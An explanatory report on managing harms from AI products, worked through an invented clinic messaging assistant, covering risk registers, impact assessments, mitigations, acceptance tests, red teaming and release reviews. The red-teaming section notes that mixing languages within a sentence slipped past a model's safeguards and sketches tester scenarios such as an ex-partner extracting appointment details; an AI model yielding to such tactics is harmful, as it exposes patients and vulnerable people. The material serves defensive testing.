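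The participants' comments suggest that many spent the extra time thinking hard, although extra time can also be a sign of confusion. One, who worked on code generation, said at first that the societal harms in that field were very low, and listed none. After reading the sticky stories, they called the scenario "very implausible" but conceded that a model could become too closely fitted to English. People with ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one asked whether it was all right to copy and paste a story as the answer. The five champions in the study did about equally well with either kind of story.

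Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or rewriting terms and conditions. None of the three who had read ordinary stories described a definite change to a product, although one had passed on ideas to the company's responsible AI team. People who had changed something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the replies. The follow-up therefore can't show that the stories had a lasting effect or that any product became safer.

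### When a story is too vivid

About one sticky story in nine was irrelevant to the product, compared with one ordinary story in 50. Nahar and colleagues consider this a minor drawback given the extra attention, and note that some of the stories were overly dramatic. But the drawback may be greater for the people they most want to reach. An engineer who already thinks the subject doesn't apply to his model will feel vindicated by an irrelevant story.

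Vivid stories can also distort a team's priorities. In the last step of the process, the team chooses stories for their severity, however unlikely they are. The researchers cite evidence that people judge a risk by how strongly they feel about it. They treat this as a reason to make stories severe, but it is equally a reason for caution. At the clinic, a computer that sends the wrong medicines to hundreds of patients makes a much more vivid story than a woman who can't get through by telephone. Yet the team put the chance of the medicine error at 1 in 10,000 a year, while the telephone problem may already be happening every week.

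The clinic's team can avoid most of this by ranking the harms before choosing which to tell as stories. It should put the count next to each story and have somebody who knows the system check every detail. The team already has a suitable story, about the woman who describes her chest pain in a phrase that is translated word for word and waits all weekend. The story is concrete, the harm is severe, most engineers would find it surprising, and the team already has the count.

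### One risk, four readers

The story can persuade people that the risk is real, but it doesn't tell them what to do on Monday. An engineer needs to know how to reproduce the failure and when it counts as fixed. A designer needs to see what the patient sees. A manager needs to know what decision to make and what happens if she puts it off, and the support staff need an instruction they can follow with a telephone ringing. The clinic's team writes the same risk in four ways:

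| Reader | Form | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A ticket with an acceptance test, a check that the work has to pass before it counts as finished | "The assistant marked 3 of 30 urgent messages from second-language writers as routine. Collect 50 messages that describe an emergency in phrases translated word for word. Done when the assistant marks all 50 as urgent and false alarms stay under 200 a month." |
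| Designer | A diagram of one patient's weekend | "Friday, 18:05: she writes about her chest. 18:06: the assistant offers her Tuesday, and she decides it can't be serious. Monday, 08:00: a receptionist reads her message. What could we show her at 18:06 that would make her call an ambulance?" |
| Manager | A one-page summary | "About three times a month, the assistant treats an urgent message from a second-language writer as routine. On a Friday evening, this can leave it unread for 62 hours, and the patient could die. Please decide before release whether to pay a nurse to read messages at weekends or turn the assistant off when we are closed." |
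| Receptionist | A note beside the screen | "On Mondays, read the weekend's messages first. If a patient describes pain, breathing or bleeding in words you don't understand, take the message to the nurse at once. You don't have to decide whether it is an emergency." |

All four versions refer to the same entry in the clinic's *risk register*, the team's running list of harms, with each harm's rating and the team's response. The entry can be short: "Urgent message from a second-language writer marked as routine. Severity 5. Three a month, out of 30. Fix before release." If the engineer runs a new test and the count changes, the product manager corrects the entry and then the four versions. Without a shared entry, the manager could still be making decisions based on three a month when the engineer has measured eight.

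The receptionist's version can leave out the rate of missed messages, and the manager's can leave out the test phrases, but every version should include what could happen to the patient. An engineer who sees only "improve recall for non-native text" may reasonably give it lower priority than a bug that annoys everyone. As with the description of the system, people in each role should be able to question the risk as well as read about it.

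### One page or a full report

Companies often record all this in a long impact assessment. To see whether a shorter document would work better, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues worked with developers, compliance experts and members of the public to design a one-page card (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025). The card lists a system's benefits, data and risks, puts each risk next to its mitigation, and marks which people each risk affects. Its phrases are usually no more than 11 words long, and a code links to the full report.

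They then gave 235 people the card for one AI system and a full report for another. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition and the other read number plates in the car park. Participants wrote an email for or against each system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system.

| Readers | Email quality out of 5, card and report | Average time, card and report | Preferred the card |
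|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3.53 and 2.17 | 6 min 5 s and 7 min 40 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 and 2.31 | 7 min 24 s and 9 min 55 s | 58% |
| Public | 2.92 and 1.91 | 5 min 26 s and 6 min 34 s | 70% |

Every group, including the experts, used the card more effectively than the report. But two of the researchers marked the emails, and they gave high marks for specific arguments about risks, data, benefits and mitigations. The card sets these out under separate headings, which makes such an email easier to write. The marks measure how well people could use what they had read, not whether they recommended the right thing or would have noticed a risk that the card left out.

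Some readers worried about this. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite a study in which people understood a short card about an AI model better than a long one but trusted it slightly less. That doubt is useful if it leads a reader to open the full report. A clinic could give its manager one page for the decision, with a link to the evidence.

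The research they draw on also suggests that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30 percent", and absolute figures better than relative ones. The clinic could truthfully say that the assistant is nearly six times as likely to miss an urgent message from a second-language writer, but "3 of 30, compared with 3 of 170" gives a clearer idea of the problem. Red makes a risk seem greater, and people have trouble telling whether orange or yellow is worse, so the team should always write the risk level in words too.

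The team needs to choose who writes the full report with the same care. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, practitioners supplied the answers for a real system and two compliance experts reviewed them. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then evaluated the result against a generic template. Dividing the work this way suits the clinic, whose engineer knows what the assistant does but may not recognise a legal problem in it.

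### Making time to talk about harm

Documents won't help much if nobody discusses them. *What 96 Designers Taught Us About Harm* reports a survey of 96 American designers of consumer products from May and June 2023. Fifty said their teams discussed ethics and harm only occasionally or never, and four said their teams did so daily. Thirty-nine felt confident that they could identify harm from their own work, while 20 did not. Nearly half found it difficult to consider harm at all.

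When asked what would help, 70 designers chose tools or checklists, the most common answer. But the researchers cite a review that had already found 63 methods for ethical design, nearly half of them published in academic journals that many designers can't read without paying. The designers' answers about what stood in their way suggest that another checklist would have a limited effect, because it could supply some knowledge but wouldn't give them more time. The most common obstacles were conflicting goals (65) and a lack of time or resources (61), followed by a lack of knowledge or training (57).

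The designers chose to answer an unpaid survey about harm, so they probably cared more about it than most. If even they seldom discussed it at work, other teams may discuss it less. The easiest remedy is to use an existing meeting. When the clinic's team plans a piece of work, the product manager can read out one relevant entry from the risk register. Everyone then spends two minutes writing down how the planned change could make that harm better or worse. If the plan is to shorten the assistant's replies, the nurse might write, before anyone deletes it, that the line about calling an ambulance must stay.

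Some teams need longer than ten minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, Lange, Keeling and colleagues ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people at Google, which they analyse in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026). Each workshop lasts one or two days and has three phases. First, the facilitators present a story about the future of the team's technology, and participants play users, regulators, people affected by the technology and people who would abuse it. The group then discusses which values are at stake and what it is responsible for. Finally, participants write down specific things they will investigate or change.

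According to the interviews, adapting the story to the team's project mattered most. This was part of the method from early on. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) already describes workshops built around the dilemmas each team faces. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues saw that the data scientists in their study dismissed general talk about bias but paid attention to stories about their own systems.

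Lange and colleagues list 24 ways the workshops went wrong. Engineers lost interest when facilitators used terms like "deontology". In one session, the lead facilitator made a mistake about how the team's system worked, and several people visibly withdrew until a more technical colleague admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held. In another, a senior manager spoke first and justified decisions he had already made while junior staff kept quiet. The facilitators had everyone write answers before speaking and called on junior engineers by name, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging the manager. In other workshops, calling on quiet people produced only short, reluctant replies. Writing first is the safer habit for the clinic, where a receptionist may not want to contradict a doctor.

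The workshops worked best with groups of eight to 16, and commitments from groups of more than 20 were often superficial. When teams put their commitments into the documents they already used for goals and product requirements, there was evidence that they kept discussing them afterwards. There was usually little sign of follow-up when workshops ended in general discussion.

All of this comes from people judging their own programme, most of whom worked for the company. They had no formal measure of results and no systematic record of whether teams kept their commitments. Every team had volunteered, so the data scientists who ignored their templates would probably never have signed up. Even among volunteers, teams under pressure tended to postpone their workshops when they most needed them. A short item in a compulsory planning meeting reaches more people, although nobody has tested whether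 it changes more products.

### Who can raise a concern, and what happens next

Staff also have to be able to tell their managers what they have noticed, and many have something to report. Researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 developers, and over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

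Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, asked 217 software practitioners what happened to such concerns. Of the 123 who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, 75 felt their opinions were valued. About a quarter of those who answered said they could rarely or never intervene. Of the 116 who answered a question about influence, 31 said telling senior colleagues had rarely or never changed the product. Commercial priorities interfered with considering ethics, according to 14 of the 22 people whose teams put market deadlines first and 14 of the 25 whose teams put investors first.

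Women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to say that their opinions were valued. But the sample consisted largely of white men from richer countries and Black women from the global South, so the differences could come from the countries or workplaces rather than gender or race. The finding also seems to conflict with a comment from the designer survey that the burden of identifying harm falls mostly on women and other under-represented groups. The designer who made it described weighing each problem against "the personal cost of speaking up".

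People who raise concerns can put their jobs at risk. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) collected the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and interviewed 21 of them. One engineer noticed a mistake in software that simulated construction cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. The same engineer also worked on software that rounded map coordinates, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed that the system return "check further" for properties near a boundary. The client didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

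Others could act on both problems he pointed out, but the crane error was the only one the company already wanted to fix. In a third case, a manager agreed that an app should not track employees outside work, then refused the change because it was too much work. Widder and colleagues conclude from such cases that helping engineers spot problems is not enough when they lack the power to get them fixed. People with savings or no dependants found it easier to object, while immigrants could lose their right to stay along with their job. Some engineers succeeded by risking their jobs. One told a manager that he would not help rush out a hospital update that might endanger patients, and the managers reconsidered.

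People with a painful experience were probably more likely to respond to this survey, so it can't show how often companies reject concerns. It also covers all kinds of software, not just AI. But it gives a good reason to doubt any plan that stops once the team understands the risk. Several respondents described anxiety or depression after raising a concern, so a company that trains its engineers to see harms and then ignores their concerns may damage their mental health.

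The clinic can make raising a concern less risky by settling the procedure in advance. Anyone, including receptionists and contractors, may add a concern to the risk register. A named manager has to reply within a week and can accept the concern, ask for more evidence or reject it. If she rejects it, she writes down her reason under her own name, and the person who raised it can take it to the clinic's owners. The manager can still disagree, but it is harder to give "too much work" as a reason in writing, beside a description of an untreated heart attack, than in conversation.

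The form should also leave room for objections its designers didn't expect. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues cite research suggesting that ethics checklists and toolkits can limit criticism to the subjects they cover and make wider concerns seem illegitimate. If the clinic's form has a field only for which function failed, a receptionist has nowhere to write that patients with serious illnesses shouldn't have to deal with a machine at all.

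### Specialists and shared responsibility

A company can give this work to a specialist team or make it part of everyone's job. Specialists have time to learn the methods and can compare problems across products. They may also object to a release more easily, because their bonus or promotion need not depend on it. In the designer survey, people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees were more confident about identifying harm, and 11 designers credited their employer's safeguards and processes. Without such support, the work tends to be done only by people who already care about it, and 28 of the 96 respondents said they relied on their own awareness and learning.

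However, specialists can't do the work alone. The governance team that Nahar and colleagues observed was skilled and helpful, but the data scientists still did the minimum. Having specialists can even make it easier for others to pass the problem on. In Google's workshops, engineers who recognised an ethical question sometimes said that "legal would need to weigh in". Specialists also face the same commercial pressure as everyone else. Olson and colleagues cite a finding by Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) that the priority given to launching products hindered AI ethics workers inside technology companies.

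The main reason to share responsibility is that the people who work with a product every day know things a specialist doesn't. A specialist who visits the clinic twice a month won't know how patients describe chest pain or when the telephones are busiest. But if everyone is equally responsible, each person can assume that somebody else has dealt with a risk. For most teams, it is probably best for a specialist to run the process and take unresolved concerns to senior leaders, while the people who build and operate the product remain responsible for the harms in their own work. No study in this area has directly compared sharing responsibility with giving it to a specialist.

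The invented clinic is too small for a specialist team, so it hires a patient safety expert for two days a month. The expert helps write the four versions of the chest-pain risk, and the receptionist objects to her own version the same afternoon. She is supposed to read the weekend's messages first on Mondays, but the telephone queue is longest then, and she can't do both. She adds this conflict to the register. The manager replies that there is no money for a second receptionist, so the safety expert takes the matter to the clinic's owners, who agree to pay for one on Monday mornings.

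## Turning each harm into a design change, an owner and a test

The clinic's team has ranked the system's harms and explained them to the staff, but it hasn't prevented any of them yet. For each serious harm, it needs a change to the system, a test of that change, and somebody responsible for both. A warning or an extra check by staff is often the easiest change to agree on because it leaves the design alone, but it is also the most likely to fail.

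### Strong and weak mitigations

Safety specialists rank mitigations by how well they usually work. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the American government's institute for workplace safety, starts with eliminating the hazard, for example by no longer using a toxic chemical. Next come substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and, last, protective equipment. The EU's AI Act has a similar order for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and also provide information and, where appropriate, training.

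An AI team has roughly six choices, listed from strongest to weakest. The invented clinic applies them to the patient who takes her old blood thinner with the new one.

| Mitigation | At the clinic | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build the feature | The assistant does not handle prescriptions | Patients telephone instead, and a receptionist makes the same mistake |
| Remove the capability or permission | The assistant cannot request blood thinners | Another dangerous medicine is missing from the list |
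| Change the design | When a hospital letter arrives, the clinic's software locks the patient's repeat prescriptions until a doctor has read it | The letter arrives late |
| Add an automatic safeguard | The pharmacy's software blocks a second blood thinner | The hospital supplied the new one, so the pharmacy has no record of it |
| Add human review | A nurse approves every request | She approves 40 in a row without opening the letters |
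| Warn the user | The assistant tells patients not to take a medicine that the hospital has replaced | The patient doesn't realise that the two medicines do the same job |

The order is only a rule of thumb, as the top row shows. If the team drops a feature, patients may be left with something no safer, so it has to compare each choice with what people would do instead. The team decides to remove the permission for blood thinners and add the lock, which also covers dangerous medicines that nobody thought to list.

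Warnings and human review are weak because they work only if somebody pays attention at the right moment. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), written for hospitals investigating accidents, gives the example of a patient who slid off a chair while nurses were washing him. Retraining the nurses is a weak response. Extra staff for patients likely to fall would be better, and a shower chair with secure straps would be better still. The institute accepts weak actions as a temporary measure but wants at least one stronger action for every cause.

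How people carry out a review also matters. The toolkit rates having one person check another's calculation as weak, and having two nurses calculate a dose independently as stronger. People who review an AI system's work usually see its answer first, so their judgment is not independent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent even among very experienced ones.

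These figures suggest that a clinic should have its reviewers judge a message before they see the assistant's label. The AI was simulated, so the figures don't predict how often a nurse would miss an emergency.

### Looking beyond the model

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that focusing on improving the model when an AI system makes a mistake leads teams to overlook safeguards around the model, monitoring, human oversight and the user interface. To address missed messages, the clinic could improve its model, but it could also have the message form ask about symptoms, raise an alarm if no urgent message arrives all day, or tell patients when a person will read what they wrote.

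Hong and colleagues adapt STPA, the method the clinic used to trace causes, so that it produces mitigations. The team inverts a hazard into a *constraint*, a condition that the system must always meet. It then looks for controllers that can enforce the constraint, which may be people, software or procedures. A controller may prevent the hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause harm, or limit the damage. Finally, the team asks how each controller could fail, and revises the design.

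The researchers tried this on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. GPT-4o also suggested 10 to 15 designs for each hazard they examined. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, but people still had to choose what mattered.

The last step was the most useful. To deal with the lack of monitoring, the researchers had designed a dashboard of the assistant's performance. When they asked how the dashboard could fail, they realised that nothing made anyone look at it, and that an operator who got too many notifications might stop checking it. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones, and a person to check in with the operator every month. Nothing makes anyone look at the clinic's urgent queue either after the nurse has gone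 home.

This was a single worked example in a position paper. The researchers judged the results themselves, did not compare the method with another, and did not test whether the new design prevented any harm. They also chose to work on only three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent. Their list included a more alarming one, that the assistant might recommend trails in hazardous conditions. Being able to list many hazards with little effort doesn't help a team much if it then chooses the wrong ones to work on.

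### Several layers

Because any one mitigation can fail, companies often combine several. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft describes four layers. Developers choose a suitable model, then add a safety system that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. They also give the model instructions and reliable source material, and they design the interface so that people use the product sensibly.

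In the report, Microsoft's Phi-4 model, which can process speech, inferred sensitive facts about speakers, such as their personality or country of origin, in 27 percent of test prompts. Instructing it not to do so reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the model could still make these inferences, and Microsoft released it for other developers to use, so anyone who leaves out the instruction loses the protection. For a clinic, an instruction never to request blood thinners is useful, but it is much weaker than a pharmacy connection that can't send such a request.

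Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) puts more emphasis on what AI agents are allowed to do. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, can use only the data and capabilities that its user already has. It must also get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. The approval step has the usual weaknesses of human review. The limit on access is stronger, but a user may have far more access than the task needs. The clinic should give its assistant a separate account that can do only a few things, because a receptionist's account would let it do everything she can.

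In another case from the report, Microsoft's team worried that people using Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, would leave out important details. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight, which can make a blood clot more likely. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions, which could help even if the model's medical knowledge stayed the same.

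These cases show what a large company does but are weak evidence of how well those practices work. Microsoft reports that Cowork resisted attacks better in its tests but gives no figures and doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

### From a harm to a constraint and a test

Suppose the company that supplies the clinic's model has a ten-minute outage. A patient writes about chest pain, and the assistant gets no answer from the model. It sends a stock reply thanking her and closes the message. The hazard is that a message is closed before anyone has judged its urgency. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the assistant must never close a message it has not classified.

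An engineer can write ordinary code that sends any message without a label to the nurse instead of closing it. To test the code, he sends 100 messages with the model disconnected, including some that are empty or contain only a photo, and checks that all 100 reach her.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement also recommends that every action have a named person and a completion date. If senior managers reject an action, the team should record the reason and choose a replacement. The clinic adds a condition that would reopen the analysis. Four entries in its risk register now look like this, with each role standing for one named person:

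| Constraint | Change | Test | Owner and date | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant must never close a message it has not classified | The software sends messages without a label to the nurse | Cut off the model during 100 messages; all reach her | Engineer, 12 January | The clinic replaces its messaging software |
| The assistant must not request blood thinners | Remove the permission | Ask for each one by every name and common misspelling; nothing reaches the copy of the pharmacy system | Engineer, 12 January | A new blood thinner comes into use |
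| The assistant must not accept messages when no nurse is on duty | The form closes half an hour before she leaves and shows the emergency number | Try to send a message every hour for a week that includes a public holiday | Product manager, 19 January | The nurse's hours change |
| The assistant must not reveal an appointment to someone who has only a password | It first sends a code to the patient's phone | Log in with only a password and ask in 50 ways | Designer, 26 January | The clinic introduces family accounts |

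The clinic's manager had to either pay a weekend nurse or turn the assistant off when the clinic is closed. She chose to turn it off, which takes no staff time and removes the hazard of an urgent message arriving at six on a Friday. But an urgent message that arrives at four can still wait until Monday if the assistant marks it as routine.

### What a test can prove

No code can guarantee that the assistant will recognise every urgent message. The team can only estimate how often the assistant will miss one, so they have to agree on an acceptable miss rate before running the test. The AI Act likewise requires developers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

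Suppose the assistant recognises all 300 urgent messages in a test. If its true rate of missing them is *p*, the chance of it missing none of 300 independent messages is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The team can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant misses no more than about 1 percent of such messages. With 200 urgent messages a month, that could still mean two missed every month.

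The test is still worth running. If the assistant's miss rate were still 3 percent, it would have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing, so a pass would be strong evidence of improvement, though it couldn't show that the problem has gone. To rule out more than one missed message a month with the same confidence, the team would need about 600 messages without a failure. Ruling out more than one a year would take about 7,200, which is three years' worth of the clinic's urgent messages.

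The engineer's ticket for second-language writers required only 50 test messages. Even if all 50 pass, the true miss rate could be nearly 6 percent, or almost two of the 30 urgent messages these patients send each month. The ticket is a reasonable start, but the team shouldn't consider the problem solved when he closes the ticket.

The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent and resemble what patients write. Three hundred rewordings of ten messages are closer to ten tests than to 300. If the engineer fixes a failure by adjusting the assistant until that message passes, he needs new messages for the next test.

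A test should also limit the opposite mistake, because an assistant that marked everything as urgent would otherwise pass with a perfect score. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, it measured how often they refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Clinics and other developers who have written their rules in ordinary language can turn them into repeatable tests with ASSERT, a free tool from Microsoft, but someone still has to decide whether the rules are right.

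### Comparing two mitigations

The team considers two ways to catch the six urgent messages that the assistant misses each month. A nurse could read every message that the assistant marks as routine, and do so within an hour. Or the form could ask patients, in their own language, whether they have chest pain, trouble breathing or heavy bleeding, and send every message with a "yes" to the nurse, whatever the assistant decides. All the figures are invented, and the team would have to check them in a trial.

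| Per month | Nurse reads all routine messages | Form asks about symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed urgent messages caught, out of 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra messages for the nurse | 19,608 | 404 |
| Time for each | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total staff time | 109 hours | 13 hours |
| Staff time for each urgent message caught | 36 hours | 3.4 hours |

The nurse catches only half because some messages mislead her for the same reason they misled the assistant. On these figures, the question on the form is better, because it takes about an eighth of the time and catches one more message.

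But 400 of the 404 extra messages are false alarms, on top of the 198 the nurse already gets, so she may start to skim. With the question in place, 198 real emergencies reach her each month. If the extra alarms make her overlook 2 percent of those emergencies, she misses about four, which cancels the gain. The team can measure this in the staff trial by adding made-up emergencies to her queue, with her agreement, and counting how many she catches.

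The extra alarms would also exceed the limit of 200 a month in the engineer's ticket. He can't raise that limit alone, because it protects the nurse. She agrees to a trial if the clinic gives her 13 hours a month for the extra work.

### Mitigations that cause harm

False alarms are the most common side effect of a mitigation, and whether they are acceptable depends on who they harm. While testing an image generator, Microsoft's team found that it sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. That is sensible when a false alarm only means that somebody doesn't get a picture, but at the clinic each one leaves less attention for the next real emergency.

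Human review can take more time than a team expects. In the clinic's staff trial, a receptionist has to read and send every reply the assistant drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system who had similar drafts and used only 19.4 percent of them. The software had written a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which access to drafts increased the time primary care doctors spent reading and did not change the time they spent replying.

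*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials nearly always had to edit the drafts. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work. Newer models' drafts may need less editing, but somebody still has to read each one, and drafts that are nearly always right may be harder to read carefully.

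Some mitigations move a harm to other people. The code that keeps out a violent former partner also shuts out a patient who has no mobile phone, and it doesn't stop the former partner if he has the victim's phone. When the form closes at weekends, a deaf patient who can't telephone loses her easiest way to reach the clinic. Other patients will save their messages until Monday morning, so the second receptionist will still be busy.

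A warning can fail because it is in the wrong language. Microsoft found that its Phi-3.5 model sometimes refused a harmful request in English when the person had written in another language. If the clinic's assistant switched to English in the same way when advising a patient to call an ambulance, the warning would fail for patients who can't read English.

Mitigations can also create privacy risks. For example, Hong and colleagues thought it would be easy and potentially effective to connect their hiking assistant to users' social media or fitness accounts so that it could personalise its suggestions. That would solve a minor problem by collecting a lot of private information. The clinic's team should therefore ask who each mitigation could harm, just as it did for the original design.

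### Red teaming from the list of harms

*Red teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave. Acceptance tests check for failures the team has already described, while red teamers look for new ways to cause them. Microsoft's red team ran more than 100 of these operations in 2025, up from 67 in 2024.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of hostile prompts for testing language models. Nineteen tested only single messages, not conversations. Ten reused other people's collections and mostly inherited the definitions of harm that came with them. Some found that the collections contained many versions of the same request. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields.

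Most of these people were students or academics, and only three worked in industry, so the interviews don't show how companies test their products. Microsoft, for instance, reports using outside specialists in biological, chemical and cyber weapons. But the interviews do show why a small team shouldn't just download a public collection. The team would learn whether the clinic's assistant gives bomb-making instructions, but not whether it offers a Tuesday appointment to a man with a tight chest.

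One participant began instead with the purpose of the application and the people who would use it. The clinic can do the same with its list of harms, because each entry already describes a person and a bad outcome. The team then adds what the tester knows at the start, what they try, and what would count as a failure. One tester plays the former partner, who has the password, says he has lost his phone, and asks over several messages whether "my appointment" is before lunch. Another plays the man with the tight chest, who first asks about a sick note and mentions the pain only in his fourth message.

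The testers should include the nurse and a few people who write in a second language. One participant in the interviews found that mixing languages within a sentence was a good way to get past a model's safeguards. Patients may mix languages because they don't know the English word. The team should also leave an hour for unscripted testing, because testers who follow a list of harms will mostly find the harms on that list.

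The testers should use the clinic's isolated copies of its booking and pharmacy systems. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* recommends this kind of set-up for testing software that handles patients' messages. The engineer should check the isolation before every session, because the testers will be trying to make the assistant do something dangerous.

### When to start again

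A passed test applies only to the system the team tested. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may trust a new model because it is better overall and fail to check how it works with the rest of their product. Microsoft reviewed more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and saw a growing number in which a team had replaced the model in an existing product.

The clinic's team agrees to reopen the analysis if the assistant gets a new model, tool or permission, or a new group of users, such as the patients of a second clinic. It will also do so after any incident, if monthly messages pass 25,000, or if false alarms exceed the limit that the nurse accepted. The team will repeat every test when the model changes. When a new group of users is added, it will also go back to the list of stakeholders, because the old tests may not include any messages like the ones those users would write.

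These conditions are useless if nobody notices when one occurs. An instruction in the register for the engineer to retest after an update is a new procedure, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement would class as a weak action. He therefore sets the software to keep using the old model until someone records the test results for the new one. If the supplier withdraws the old model before then, the assistant stops and patients see the clinic's telephone number.

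The first condition is met before the assistant has been released. The product manager still wants the next version to read test results, which would be a new permission. The team returns to the 11 harms it had set aside because the assistant couldn't see medical records, and starts with the first one.

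## Reviews, release decisions and legal duties

The clinic's engineer wrote the tests that his own work has to pass, and the product manager who reads the results wants to release the assistant in February. Both are honest, but both want the project finished, so someone who doesn't should check the analysis. Someone also needs the power to refuse release. This may be a different person, because many reviewers can only advise. A team should find out early which of its reviewers can block a release.

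### Microsoft's procedure

Microsoft's published *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) sets out an unusually detailed review. The team names its reviewers on the first page and describes the system in plain language. For each intended use, it lists who could benefit or be harmed. It also chooses one of five descriptions of people's role, which range from only responding to alerts to approving every action before the system takes it. The team then records unsupported uses, known limits, predictable failures and possible misuse, and lists all the harms in one table with its first ideas for mitigation.

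Three questions on the form decide whether specialists will look at the case. The team has to say whether use or misuse of the system could:

- affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, including access to healthcare
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights

If any answer is yes, the system has what Microsoft calls a *sensitive use*, and the team must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. The clinic's assistant would qualify on the first two questions.

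Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) gives the example of an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds. The team developing it realises that an insurer could use the predictions to refuse to pay for longer stays. The team lists this as an unsupported use because it didn't design the system for that purpose. It still checks the use against the three questions, finds that it is sensitive, and submits the system for review. If unsupported uses were exempt from this check, a team could avoid review by saying that it never intended the harmful use.

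The sign-off at the end of the form is weaker. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on the document, and at minimum the team's own product or programme manager checks that it is complete. This is a weaker check because a complete form can still describe a dangerous product, and the manager usually wants to release it. The team must get its approvals before development begins, and must update the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

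Microsoft has since rewritten the internal standard behind these forms. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns the relevant requirements. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases this way and more than 450 sensitive uses. Over 30 percent of the sensitive cases involved agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, including Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and arranges meetings.

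A review can also end in a limited release. Cowork went to customers in a small programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Copilot Health opened in May to selected American adults because the team had done its user research with people like them.

The published numbers count only submissions, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers changed or stopped a product. The detailed cases that Microsoft chose to publish all ended in release. The council that oversees responsible AI is also only partly independent, because the president and chief technology officer who lead it are responsible for the company's business too. They are less involved in any one product than its manager is, but they are under no less pressure to sell.

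### Everyday harms and catastrophic risks

The companies that build the most advanced models have a second set of rules, usually called *frontier safety frameworks*. Each company names capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, tests its models for them, and sets out the safeguards required for any model that has them. Almost nothing on the clinic's list would count as a catastrophe, so a model could pass every test and still tell a man with a tight chest to wait until Tuesday.

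| Company | Frontier framework | Main catastrophic risks | Where it deals with everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, with regular risk reports | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research; misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend | Usage policy, and a 2025 approach to physical, psychological, economic and societal harm and loss of autonomy |
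| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, misaligned models | Content policies, and reviews by an internal responsibility and safety council |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Usage policies, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave |

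The companies revise these documents often. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and had published a second one in May. OpenAI (2026) presents the second as an account of how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently, so if a company announces that a model is within its framework, readers have to check which one it means.

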